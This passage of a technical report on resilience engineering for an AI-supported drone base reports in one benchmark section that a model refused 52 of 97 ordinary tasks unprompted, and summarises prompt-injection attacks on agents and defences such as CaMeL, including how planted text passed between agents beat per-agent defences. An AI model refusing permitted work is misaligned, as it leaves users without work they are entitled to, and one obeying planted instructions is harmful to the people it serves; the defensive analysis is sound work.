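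If the database were down 10 hours a year, the tool server would be open only about 0.1 percent of the time, but an attacker who can crash the database can choose those hours.

The conflict shrinks once the base considers each order separately.

| Order | If an attacker gives it | If nobody can give it | When the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land at the nearest safe site | The base loses part of its patrol | A drone may hit an aircraft | Allow |
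| Change the patrol route | An intruder gets a gap in the fence | The old patrol continues | Block |
| Send video outside the base | Sensitive information leaks | Someone waits for the video | Block |

The base can reduce the remaining risk by storing a key on each drone, so that flight control can verify the operator's landing order without the database. The order would then go through even if the database crashed, but an attacker without the key could not issue it.

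Even after analysis, safety and security requirements still conflict when a drone loses both its satellite positioning and its backup navigation. The base must either land the drone, leaving a stretch of fence unwatched, or let it fly on and risk hurting someone. CISA and its partners recommend that AI systems fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations, but that does not settle the choice here because landing the drone is itself a disruption. The Blue team in the wargame ranked death and injury as worse than failure to defend the base, which implies landing. Whoever is responsible for the base should decide this in advance so that a programmer does not make the choice by default.

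### Attacks and faults in one tree

Pairwise comparison finds conflicts but does not estimate how a change affects the overall risk. An attack-fault tree, which adds deliberate attacks to an ordinary fault tree, is meant to estimate that effect. Pekaric and colleagues built SAFT-GT, a set of tools that generates such trees for a running system, and tried it on a drone in their laboratory.

A safety engineer first draws a fault tree by hand for an event such as "drone crashes into a person" and marks the events in the tree that an attacker could also cause, such as lost messages. Software tools then record which software components exchange data and which libraries and versions they use. The tools search public databases for known vulnerabilities in those libraries, build an attack tree for each vulnerable component, and attach it to the fault tree where an attack could cause a marked event.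 Finally, a program calculates the mean time until the event at the top of the fault tree.

The calculation needs a rate for each attack. Pekaric and colleagues take a published estimate, p, of the probability that someone will exploit the vulnerability, and assume that the attack reaches this probability after 30 days. The daily rate is then

λ = −ln(1 − p)/30.

If p is 5 percent, λ is about 0.0017 a day, or one successful attack every 585 days on average. If there are two such vulnerabilities and either alone can cause the crash, the average falls to about 292 days. Patching one restores it to 585.

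Pekaric and colleagues say that engineers should not treat the result as a prediction, and should only compare it with the result for another configuration of the same system. That is wise, because p describes exploitation anywhere in the world and contains no information about who wants to enter this base. (The paper states at one point that a falling mean time means a safer state. This must be a slip, since a shorter time to failure is worse.)

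The test system had 21 software components and 265 dependencies on other software. The tools found 77 known vulnerabilities linked to the hazard, and the largest fault tree grew from 33 nodes to 1,845. A full run took about 15 minutes. Most of that time went to searching for vulnerabilities and listing dependencies, and the final calculation took under 4 seconds. The analysis is fast enough to repeat after every software update but much too slow to help during an attack.

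The evidence that the method is useful is weaker. Seven experts, all researchers, attended a two-hour workshop of presentations and discussions but did not use the tools. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but only one called it applicable, and six were neutral. Only two considered the central step, combining attack trees with fault trees, relevant in practice, and five were neutral. One expert doubted that people should rely on the calculated figures, since many successful attacks are never publicly recorded.

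For the base, the larger limitation is that SAFT-GT searches for known vulnerabilities in conventional software. It might detect an old library that lets an attacker flood the drones with messages. It would not find the blanket by the east fence, a planted instruction on a sign, or an agent that oversteps its authority unless an engineer added them by hand. It also omits information leaks that do not cause a failure, and so leaves out one of the base's four losses. A locked console would appear in the tree only if someone had already listed it as a reason a drone might fail to land.

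## How is resilience specified and measured?

Engineers specify resilience by stating how much of a function must survive a disturbance and how soon the rest must return. They usually measure it by plotting performance over time and calculating how much was lost. They do both on the assumption that prevention sometimes fails. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (SP 800-160 Volume 2, 2021) assumes that an attacker will get in and stay for a long time, possibly undetected.

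### Four goals, with a number for each

NIST's four goals are to anticipate trouble, withstand it, recover from it and adapt. They apply to fires and floods as well as attacks, but they are too general to test. The same is true of the requirement that "the system shall have resilience with respect to cyber attacks", whose adequacy is questioned by SERC (2021), a research centre funded by the US defence department. A tester would not know which attack to stage or what result would count as a failure. NIST starts its analysis from eight narrower objectives, such as limiting the damage, and expects engineers to restate these for their own system.

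For the drones, with invented numbers, the goals might lead to these requirements.

| Goal | NIST's meaning | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Stay informed and prepared | In 9 of 10 unannounced drills, staff shall start a suitable response within 5 minutes. |
| Withstand | Continue essential functions | After the loss of any one charging shed, the drones shall still cover at least 70 percent of the perimeter. |
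| Recover | Restore functions during and after the trouble | Coverage shall return to its normal level within 5 hours, using only drones whose software matches an approved copy. |
| Adapt | Change functions, or what supports them, as conditions change | Within 60 days of a disturbance, the base shall stage it again as a test and lose at least a quarter less coverage. |

NIST points out that a system can withstand an attack that nobody has detected. The 5 hours for recovery should therefore start when coverage falls, because the attack might never be detected. The software check is needed because an attacker may use the confusion of a recovery to get back in. If a drone returned to the fence after an hour but carried the attacker's software, the coverage figure would improve while the base became less safe.

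The last requirement covers only what the base can learn from its own problems. NIST also has in mind changes that an organisation can anticipate, such as a supplier's plan to replace the vision model.

A design that serves one goal can work against another. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are sturdier than wooden ones but cost more and are harder to restore after a failure.

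### The performance curve

A performance curve shows how well a system does its job before, during and after a disturbance. Many engineers call it a resilience curve, but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve" because the graph shows performance. Engineers can use it to measure the level of performance before the disturbance, how far it falls, how long it takes to recover and its level afterwards.

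The loss is the area between normal and actual performance. If N is the normal level and Q(t) is the level at time t, then

L = ∫ (N − Q(t)) dt,

taken from the start of the disturbance to the end of the recovery. *Quantitative evaluation of consecutive resilience cycles in stock market performance* (2019) attributes the original version to Bruneau and colleagues, who worked on earthquakes and always measured from 100 percent.

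Suppose the base is choosing between two layouts. Design A charges most of its drones in one shed near the fence. Design B charges them in several smaller sheds, so the drones spend more time flying to and from their chargers and normally cover only 95 percent of the perimeter. Suppose an electrical fault then shuts down one shed, and coverage falls immediately and recovers at a constant rate. The figures are illustrative.

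| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Level before | 100% | 95% |
| Lowest level | 40% | 75% |
| Time to recover | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| Level afterwards | 100% | 95% |
| Loss | ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 | ½ × 20 × 4 = 40 |

Loss is measured in percentage-point hours, so design A's loss is equivalent to leaving the whole perimeter unwatched for three hours. Design B meets the requirements to withstand and recover, and design A fails both.

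Other measures of the same curves can rank the designs differently. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, sorts the usual measures into magnitude, duration, area and rate. By rate of recovery, design A is slightly better, regaining 6 points an hour to design B's 5. The baseline matters too. Measured from 100 percent, design B would lose 60 during the fault and another 5 in every ordinary hour. Whether that ordinary loss is acceptable depends on how often faults happen.

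Real resilience curves are rarely triangular. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that performance may fall gradually and stay low for some time before repairs begin. If design A's drones wait three hours for an electrician, the loss rises from 300 to 480.

An analyst also has to decide where a disturbance starts and ends. If design A counts as recovered at 95 percent instead of 100, its recovery time drops by 50 minutes, while its loss changes by less than 1 percent. A requirement on recovery time therefore needs to define "recovered", while a requirement on loss is less sensitive to that definition.

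Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, tried to automate this decision. They trained models to mark the stages of a disturbance on simulated wireless networks with one to three of four transmitters switched off. They then applied the models, without retraining, to a simulated airport in severe weather. The best models' resilience figures were off by less than 1 percent on average for the networks and by 1.7 to 9.6 percent for the airport. That is accurate enough to tell two designs apart, but perhaps not to settle a dispute with a supplier over a 5 percent shortfall.

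The models did not identify adaptation as a separate stage. Performance in the network data looked the same after recovery as before the disturbance, so Strzoda and colleagues gave both periods one label. A single curve for the base would have the same limitation. Only a second disturbance can show whether the base learned anything from the first, so the requirement to adapt calls for a repeat.

### What the area leaves out

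The area depends on what the engineer plots. If the base measures coverage by where its drones are, the curve will stay at 100 percent on a snowy night while the vision model misses most of the people below. Plotting the share of test intruders that the system reports would show this failure, though it would take more work.

A curve also describes only one disturbance. Design B's sheds help when one of them fails, but not when it snows, because all the drones in both designs run the same vision model. Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte (2024) argue in *Do we practice what we preach?* that many researchers define resilience as a general capacity and then measure it with a single event. In their example, a flood that the dikes hold back doesn't show how well the pumps behind them work. They recommend using several curves.

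One way to combine loss and recovery time is to estimate the probability that both stay within set limits (*Network resilience*, 2020). If the base staged 20 different disturbances and design B stayed within its limits in 17, the score would be 85 percent. But the score depends on the choice of disturbances. If the base added five kinds of bad weather and design B exceeded its limits in all of them, the score would fall to 68 percent without any change to the drones. An attacker would also choose a disturbance in which the design exceeds its limits.

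In a system of systems, the engineer has to ask whose performance the curve shows. During the San Francisco blackout, a curve of robotaxi trips would have dropped to zero when Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. For a fire crew trying to get through, the suspension was probably the start of the recovery. A company that had promised the regulator it would lose few trips would have had a reason to keep its cars on the road. An average can hide a similar conflict inside the base, because design B's 75 percent might mean complete coverage of three sides and none of the north fence.

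Finally, the area ignores any level below which the mission fails. Suppose the base needs at least 60 percent coverage to stop an intruder. Design A is below that level for 3 hours and 20 minutes, and design B never is. A loss of 300 could also come from a 3-point dip that lasts 100 hours, which might go unnoticed. The depth of the drop matters most when an intruder caused the fault, because he will come while coverage is lowest. I'm inclined to put a minimum level in every such requirement and use the area only to compare designs that stay above it.

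### Woods's objection

In *Resilience is a Verb*, David Woods (2018) argues that resilience is a set of capabilities for future action, not a state that a system reaches. The ability to stretch, which he calls graceful extensibility, must exist before the surprise that requires it. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse when events push a system past its limits.

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), Woods proposes measuring how close a system is to saturation, the point where it has no capacity left to respond. The drone operator described earlier could handle 10 alerts a minute. The operator keeps up at either 2 or 9 alerts a minute, so the performance curve is flat, but at 9 almost any new problem will cause a backlog. San Francisco's remote workers were in a similar position in the afternoon before the requests surged. Woods's measure could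 give a warning before the performance curve records a collapse.

The base could turn this into a requirement, for example that the agent shall group related alerts whenever the rate stays above 7 a minute for 5 minutes. Woods would probably accept the idea but distrust the threshold of 7. He argues that a system's limits keep changing and that the people in charge tend to be overconfident about where those limits are. An operator who handles 10 alerts a minute at noon may manage only 6 at 4 am.

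He also argues that pressure to follow the plan makes people worse at handling situations it did not anticipate, which is a problem for anyone who writes requirements. If the base marks staff down for every departure from the checklist, their drill scores will rise, but they may be less willing to improvise in an emergency the checklist does not cover.

Woods's evidence comes mostly from case studies of places such as emergency rooms, space shuttle mission control and internet companies. They show convincingly that people keep systems going in ways their designers never planned. They are less useful for predicting which organisation will cope next time, since researchers usually know how a case ended when they study it.

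With a performance curve, the base can check a design against a named disturbance, compare it with another design, and hold a supplier to a numerical target. With Woods's approach, the base can check how much capacity is in reserve, whether staff may depart from the plan, and whether another unit would send help. An outsider could also choose a disturbance and keep it secret until the exercise starts. The exercise could reveal a weakness, but a good result would not prove that the base is ready for the next surprise.

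### Designs that provide resilience

**Diverse redundancy** gives one job to several components that should fail in different ways. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) runs three vision models at once and uses a simple voter to take the majority answer. If each model missed 2 percent of the people in view and their mistakes were independent, two or more would miss the same person only 0.12 percent of the time.

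Because such models often share mistakes, Wen and colleagues include the overlap in their calculations. In a simple version, p is each model's error rate and α is the chance that a second model is wrong when the first one is. The majority is then wrong with probability

F = 3αp − 2α²p.

With α at 0.1, the three models together miss 0.56 percent of people. With α at 0.5, they miss 2 percent, the same as one model alone, so buying two extra models would not reduce the base's miss rate.

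Wen and colleagues found that two models can be more reliable than three, and the formula suggests why. A two-model system gives a wrong answer only when both models are wrong, which has probability αp, or 1 percent in the last example. When the models disagree, the system gives no answer. Withholding an answer is useful at the base if the operator has time to look at the picture, but less useful in a car that has to brake immediately.

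Wen and colleagues' system also restarts one model at a time from a protected copy, even when nothing seems wrong, in case an attack has gone undetected. A restart can clear corrupted memory or remove an intruder's changes, but it can't help a model that never learned to recognize people in snow. In tests on traffic signs and in a driving simulator, they found that combining voting with restarts can improve correctness and safety. They assume that the voter and the restart mechanism never fail and can't be attacked.

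**Isolation** limits how far a failure spreads, as with Design B's separate sheds. NIST distinguishes between divisions that engineers build in beforehand and those that a system sets up when it detects trouble. Only the built-in divisions work against an undetected attack.

**Reduced modes** keep essential functions running with fewer or simpler parts. When one of Wen and colleagues' three models is not working, the other two must agree, and when only one is left, the voter accepts its answer. At that point, the base might prefer to stop relying on the cameras and call out the guards, if enough are available.

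**Sentinels** monitor a system for signs that it has lost a function, then reconfigure it. *Methods in Support of Secure Cyber Resilient Engineering* (Beling, 2024) describes a sentinel as a process that switches to alternative hardware and software so that operation can continue. The sentinel does not need to determine whether the cause was an attack or a fault. Beling also notes that every such mechanism costs money, adds complexity or reduces performance.

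A simple sentinel for the vision model could use warm dummies placed at known points along the fence. The base would switch to vibration sensors and guards whenever the drones missed at least 3 of the last 10 dummies. If the model normally misses 2 percent of dummies, and the drones pass 10 every 15 minutes, chance alone would trigger the switch about once every 12 days. If snow made the model miss 80 percent, the sentinel would almost certainly trigger the switch within 15 minutes. An intruder wearing a pattern that hides only him would not trigger it, because the drones would still find the dummies.

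Suppose the snow lasts 8 hours, the switch takes another 5 minutes, and the reduced mode detects 70 percent of people. The loss is 78 × 8, or 624 percentage-point hours, without the sentinel and about 241 with it. Halving the time to notice would cut the loss by only 6 more, while a reduced mode that detected 80 percent would cut it by 77. For snow, the base should spend its money on improving the reduced mode. The time to notice matters far more against an attacker who can blind the cameras and climb the fence within 10 minutes.

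Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026) tested a related design on a small research car, the Quanser QCar 2. The design activates a correction algorithm when a depth camera's distance reading is inconsistent with other sensor data. When the data were heavily corrupted, the correction reduced the distance error by up to 35 percent. The car also complied with stops more reliably and braked with less delay. Even the largest reduction would only cut a typical error of 2 metres to 1.3 metres, so the car would still need a safety margin.

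Tests of a sentinel need to cover what happens after the alarm as well as the alarm itself. SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2026) lists eight things to test in an AI-enabled system, including detection of the degradation, diagnosis of its cause, and the operator's readiness and confidence in the response. Confidence matters because an operator who distrusts the dummies might switch the cameras back on during a snowstorm. In a simulated minefield, a strategy based on the framework encountered fewer mines than the degraded model did. Comparison with a degraded model is a fairly weak test, and the base's staff would also want to know whether their sentinel does better than a standing order to call out the guards whenever it snows.

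## How much performance is resilience worth?

Resilience is worth a given loss of performance if it prevents more harm from disturbances than that loss causes. This depends on how often disturbances happen and on how much worse a severe failure is than a minor one.

Of the two charging layouts described earlier, Design A, with one main shed, normally covers 100 percent of the perimeter and loses 300 percentage-point hours of coverage per shed fault. Design B, with several smaller sheds, normally covers 95 percent and loses 40 per fault. B therefore gives up 5 points in each of the year's 8,760 hours, or 43,800 percentage-point hours, to save 260 per fault. It loses less coverage overall only if sheds fail more than 43,800/260, or about 168, times a year, which is roughly every other day and more often than at most bases. With one fault a month, A loses 3,600 percentage-point hours a year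 and B loses 44,280, including the loss from its lower normal coverage.

This linear measure ignores how deep a drop in performance goes. That is reasonable if an intruder arrives at a random time and place, because his chance of finding a gap is proportional to the unwatched share of the fence, but it is badly wrong if he sets fire to the shed himself.

Suppose the stakeholders therefore add a penalty of 10,000 percentage-point hours for every drop below 50 percent. Only A falls that far, for 100 minutes after each fault. Each fault now adds 10,300 to A's loss, and the break-even point falls from 168 faults a year to just over 4. With one fault a month, A's yearly loss is 123,600 and B's is still 44,280, so B is now better instead of A, although the drones and the faults are the same.

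Stakeholders may find it hard to say whether 10,000 is the right penalty. They could instead judge whether it should be above 3,390, the level beyond which B is the better choice at one fault a month. A penalty of 3,390 is equivalent to 28 days at 95 percent coverage, so B is the better choice if they would accept four weeks of slightly thinner patrols to avoid one deep drop.

They should also look for a third option, such as sending guards to the fence when a fault occurs. If the guards could arrive within 10 minutes, A would spend at most 10 minutes below 50 percent, and the base would give up no coverage on ordinary days. Measures that start only during a disturbance often sacrifice much less performance than ones that run all year, but they have to work at short notice.

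### Where the performance goes

Design B pays for resilience with spare capacity. Other measures use up performance in less obvious ways. The figures here are invented.

Running several diverse models on a drone uses more of its battery. If the motors draw 200 watts and each vision model draws 20, running three models instead of one raises the total from 220 to 260 watts and shortens a 40-minute flight to about 34 minutes. Checks also take time. A drone that waits 20 seconds for the operator to approve an investigation could have flown 200 metres in that time.

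False alarms from a monitor can reduce performance more than the faults the base is worried about. If the radar wrongly stops each drone for 2 minutes in every flight hour, the base loses about 3.3 percent of its patrol time, or 29,200 percentage-point hours a year. That is eight times design A's loss from monthly shed faults on the linear measure. The base may not notice the loss because each stop is short and looks like caution.

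Narrower authority prevents an agent from doing some useful things. The rule that a drone may not leave an otherwise unwatched stretch of fence stops the decoy attack, but it also stops the drone from checking some real intruders. *RATION* (2026) proposes tracking and capping measurable quantities that build up during a task, as well as requiring permission for each action. For example, the base could allow the agent 20 drone-minutes off route each night. The agent could still investigate most readings, and an attacker could draw drones away for at most 20 minutes, however many decoys they used. An intruder can climb a fence in that time, though, so the base would still need the rule about unwatched stretches.

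### Accuracy against robustness in classifiers

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2019) showed why a classifier that resists attack might have to be less accurate when it is not under attack. In the paper's mathematical example, each input has one strong feature that matches the correct label 95 percent of the time, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with the label. A classifier that averages the weak features can be right more than 99 percent of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature slightly can make the weak features favor the wrong label, so that this classifier is nearly always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time, with or without the attack.

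More generally, let p be the chance that the strong feature is correct and δ the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs. Under attack, the classifier can be right on at most

δp/(1 − p)

of inputs. If p is 0.95, a classifier with 1 percent errors on ordinary inputs is right at most 19 percent of the time under attack.

The trade-off may be less severe for real images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that images of different classes in standard datasets lie further apart than the small changes attackers are usually allowed. A classifier that is both accurate and robust should therefore exist, but training one has proved difficult. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy of about 94 percent on ordinary images and 74 percent on attacked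 ones from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Ordinary classifiers exceed 99 percent on this dataset but fail almost completely under the same attacks.

If those figures applied at the fence, the robust model would miss 5 more of every 100 ordinary intruders and catch 74 more of every 100 who wore a computed pattern. It would catch more intruders overall only if more than about 6 percent of them wore one. Real attackers often use cruder methods, so the base might do better with the ordinary model and a vibration sensor. The figures will not be exactly the same at the base, but it could repeat the calculation with its own test images.

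### What agent defences cost

The most useful measurements for agents come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks, such as paying a bill, and 35 malicious goals that attackers plant in the data. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a defence called CaMeL, with which the agent completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent without it. In CaMeL, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. A second model reads the untrusted data but cannot call any tools. Planted text can affect which branch of the program runs, but cannot add a new step.

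Later tests found larger performance losses than these seven points, which seems a reasonable loss for that protection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with a lead agent assigning the work. They first gave each agent its own CaMeL defence. Some attacks still succeeded because one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treated it as trusted. Their extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends such text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner cannot read.

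| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeed with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack in the test, and CaMeL in each agent stopped nearly all. A fifth model, Claude Fable 5, refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack. It completed 91 percent of the other 45 without a defence and 84 percent with either version of CaMeL.

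The row for GPT-5.5 shows that the defence lowered its score by about 20 points and prevented no attacks, because none succeeded even without the defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, since stronger attacks in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested. The benchmark therefore measures the performance lost to the defence fairly well, but for the best models it provides almost no evidence of how much protection the defence adds.

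Stronger models generally lost less performance, but not always. In a second benchmark, on managing industrial equipment, GPT-5.5's score fell from 87.5 to 79.5 percent with multi-CaMeL, while Fable 5's fell by more than 20 points. With 112 tasks, each figure is uncertain by at least 6 points either way.

Most of the failed tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data and could not add steps afterwards. Committing to a plan in advance would suit the drone agent on a routine patrol. It would suit an investigation much less well, because the agent might see a moving tarpaulin and need to send a second drone, fly lower or ask the operator a question, and it could do these things only if they were already in its plan.

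*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the lost flexibility by having one agent read the untrusted data and send short hints to another, which acts on them. On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this design completed 62.9 percent of tasks, compared with 61.9 percent undefended and 30.9 percent with CaMeL. Attack success fell from 41.5 to 0.1 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to CaMeL, which originally scored about 35 percent, because the paper cut its allowed attempts from 10 to 3 to save compute.

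Longer hints helped the agent complete more tasks but also gave attackers more opportunity. Without hints, the agent completed none of 232 software repair tasks, and none of the attacks on it succeeded. With hints of up to 100 characters, it completed 62.5 percent of the tasks. An attack that Hu and colleagues designed specifically against their system succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. At that rate, an attacker who could make 15 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The design also roughly doubled the running cost and has no formal guarantee.

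Simpler defences vary just as much in their effect on performance. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o under attack completed 60.9 percent of tasks with no defence, 32.0 percent with a detector that screens for planted instructions, and 69.9 percent when the user's request was repeated after the data. Repetition is weak protection, though. In *PromptArmor* (2025), it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 55 percent to about 30 percent.

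A defence can also reduce a base's performance without improving its security. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges, on five models. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, yet Progent cut the work completed by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models with measurements. These results apply only to the versions built for that test, which may have been poor. The base runs the same risk because it would have to adapt any defence to its own tool server. It should measure both completed patrols and blocked attacks before and after adding a defence, because a large drop in completed work does not show that the defence is working.

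### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), uses a complex controller most of the time without depending on it for safety. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a switch transfers control to it before the system reaches a state from which it could not recover. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the older 747.

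For the drones, the complex controller could be the agent, which decides where each drone goes and how long it stays. The simple controller flies the drone straight home. The switch compares the remaining battery charge with what the flight home might need. If it acts too late, a headwind could bring the drone down outside the fence, and if it acts too early, the drone loses patrol time. Suppose a full battery lasts 40 minutes and ten drones together make about 131,000 flights a year. With invented failure rates, the choice might look like this.

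| Flight time left when the drone turns back | Time before turning back | Chance of running out on a flight | Drones that run out per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 34 minutes | 1 in 100 | 1,310 |
| 8 minutes | 32 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 13 |
| 12 minutes | 28 minutes | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.13 |

Raising the threshold from 6 to 8 minutes reduces patrol time by 6 percent and saves almost 1,300 drones. Going from 8 to 12 minutes takes away another 12.5 percent and saves 13 more drones. Both changes may be worthwhile, but the second has to be justified by what a falling drone might hit.

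A better switch can recover much of that time. A drone directly above its charger does not need 12 minutes to get home, so the threshold could depend on the drone's distance from the charger and the measured wind. This makes the switch more complicated, and engineers have to verify it as carefully as the simple controller. They also need a rule for switching back, because if the agent regains control as soon as the drone turns for home, it may send the drone straight out again.

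The National Academies suggest testing a run-time monitor by deliberately making the AI component fail, for example with a simulated backdoor attack, and checking that the monitor detects the failure. For the drones, testers could have the agent order a drone to stay out until its battery is empty.

Simplex depends on the simple controller having a safe action to take. Flying home is safe for one drone, but if a false wind reading sends all ten home at once, the base has the same problem as the city with the stopped robotaxis. An attacker may even prefer the reserve mode and try to trigger the switch to it rather than prevent it.

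### Choosing when attack probabilities are unknown

The break-even calculation needs a rate of disturbances. The base can estimate the rate of electrical faults from maintenance records, but it has almost no data on arson. Suppose it knows only that a quiet year brings one shed failure and a bad year brings five. The annual losses in percentage-point hours, including the penalty for deep drops, are as follows.

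| | Quiet year | Bad year | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 10,300 | 51,500 | 51,500 | 7,500 |
| Design B | 43,840 | 44,000 | 44,000 | 33,540 |

**Expected loss** weights each outcome by its probability. If q is the chance of a bad year, A's expected loss is 10,300 + 41,200q and B's is 43,840 + 160q, so B is better only if q is above about 82 percent. However, nobody knows q, and it may depend on the design. If a single fire cripples A but barely affects B, arsonists have more reason to attack A. The base may then be choosing between A in a bad year and B in a quiet one, in which case B has the lower loss.

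**Worst case** means choosing the design whose worst outcome is least bad, which is B. This method needs no probabilities, but its result depends entirely on which disasters someone thought to include. It also ignores the cost of protection in years without a disaster. With B, the base would pay 33,540 extra in every quiet year to save 7,500 in a bad one.

**Regret** is the difference between what a design cost and what the best design would have cost in the same year. Choosing the design with the smaller maximum regret favours A, whose maximum is 7,500 compared with 33,540 for B. This rule avoids paying heavily for a small gain, but its result depends on which scenarios are included. If a bad year brings 12 failures instead of five, A's maximum regret rises to 79,320 and the rule favours B. Adding a third design can also change which of the first two ranks higher, even if nobody would choose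 the third.

The last approach is to set **a fixed limit** and optimise within it. The base might require at least 50 percent coverage after the loss of any one shed, then choose the complying design with the best ordinary coverage. A fails. B complies, but a two-shed layout that normally covers 98 percent and falls to 55 would also comply, and would beat B. The weakness is that the limit rejects a design that falls to 49 percent and accepts one that falls to 51, though the real difference may be small. It also gives no credit for exceeding 50 percent. Someone has to justify that figure, and the rule doesn't cover an arsonist who burns two sheds.

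The fixed limit seems the best starting point for the base, with expected loss used for the ordinary faults that the base has records of. Regret is a useful final check, because large regret means the base is giving up a lot of performance to meet the limit, and the stakeholders may decide that this is too much.

Whatever rule designers use, they still need to say what a design should be robust against. Singh and Szajnfarber, in INCOSE's *INSIGHT* (2026), simulated 21 ways for people and AI to share the work of getting a vehicle across a minefield. Across different kinds of terrain, results varied least when a person looked for the mines, either alone or with the AI as a second opinion. These arrangements were not the fastest or safest in every terrain. On larger maps, the simulated person grew tired, and the vehicle hit more mines when the person worked alone. A design that is steady under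 one kind of change can therefore be fragile under another, and a design can also be steady because it is mediocre everywhere. The simulation's accuracy and fatigue rates were assumptions, so it is more useful for illustrating the problem than for ranking the designs.

### Whose performance?

So far, one owner has paid for the resilience and received the benefit. In a system of systems, these are often different organisations.

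As an invented example, suppose a city has 20 small power cuts a year and one of them grows into a blackout like San Francisco's. A robotaxi company could suspend its service at the first sign of each, losing $30,000 in fares every time, or $600,000 a year. If it waits, the one serious blackout costs it $100,000 in lost fares and car recovery, and costs everyone else $2 million in blocked roads and delayed ambulances. Waiting therefore saves the company $500,000 a year, a quarter of what it costs everyone else. A better warning system might reduce the suspensions to four a year, but they would still cost the company $120,000, more than the $100,000 it would lose by waiting.

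The company could correctly calculate that suspending early wastes money, while the fire department, also correctly, finds it well worth doing. An engineer who reports only that "the benefits exceed the costs" leaves out who bears the costs and who gets the benefits, which determines whether anyone will act.

Agent defences have the same problem on a smaller scale. Multi-CaMeL protects the agent that receives a message, but the agent that sends it has to keep untrusted text out of its instructions. For GPT-4.1, replacing separate defences with the shared one reduced task completion by a further 13 points. If different companies ran the two agents, the sender's company could lose business to protect the receiver's customers.

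Owners can also save money by relying on the same spare capacity. Two neighbouring bases might keep no reserve guards because each expects to borrow some from the other in an emergency. This works when only one base needs help, as in a shed fire, but if a snowstorm blinded the drones at both, neither would have guards to lend.

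## Who can impose requirements when no one controls the whole?

When no one controls the whole system, the operators of its parts can agree on requirements with each other, or a government can impose requirements on each of them. Both approaches leave gaps, because an agreement binds only the organisations that sign it and most safety laws apply to one product or one company at a time.

### Interface contracts

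An interface contract states what one system guarantees to another and what it assumes in return. It is based on assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists developed in the early 1980s to check programs that run at the same time. A system meets its contract if its guarantee holds whenever its assumption does. If the assumption fails, the other system can no longer rely on the guarantee.

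Suppose a survey company flies its own drone near the base, and the gap between it and one of the base's drones closes at 15 metres a second. The numbers are illustrative. The base's drone guarantees a separation of 30 metres, assuming that the other drone's position reports are at most 1 second old. It starts to turn away when the latest report puts the other drone 85 metres away. The two may have come 15 metres closer since that report, and breaking off the approach takes another 40 metres, which leaves 30.

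To save battery, the survey company then switches to a report every 3 seconds. The drones may now have come 45 metres closer since the last report, so nothing is left of the margin. If the latest report is a seconds old when the base's drone starts to turn, the separation in metres is

85 − 15a − 40 = 45 − 15a.

If the age of the report is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3 seconds, the drones come closer than 30 metres in two-thirds of encounters. In the worst case they collide.

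Neither system has broken its own specification. The base's drone turned away at 85 metres, as designed, and the survey company's specification only requires a report every 5 seconds. Flight tests before the change would have passed, because the survey company was then sending reports more often than it had promised. Comparing the two contracts would have exposed the problem on the first day, because the base assumed that reports were at most 1 second old and the survey company guaranteed only one every 5 seconds.

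The base could ask the survey company to guarantee a report every second, but the company may have no reason to agree. The base could instead have its own drone turn away at 115 metres whenever reports may be 3 seconds old, which would restore the 30 metres but interrupt more patrols. This still needs some cooperation, because the drone can calculate a report's age only if the company includes the time of measurement.

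Contracts can also be compatible and still allow the system to fail. Suppose two robotaxi companies each guarantee their car will clear a junction within 10 seconds, assuming the other company's car moves first. Both companies keep their contracts if neither car ever moves. Engineers therefore need to check for circular assumptions.

A contract between two parties can also depend on what everyone else does. In the earlier queue example, 70 remote workers could handle 140 requests a minute. A guarantee to answer each robotaxi promptly would have to assume that the whole fleet sends no more than that. No single car can ensure this, so the company has to.

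### Certificates that systems check when they connect

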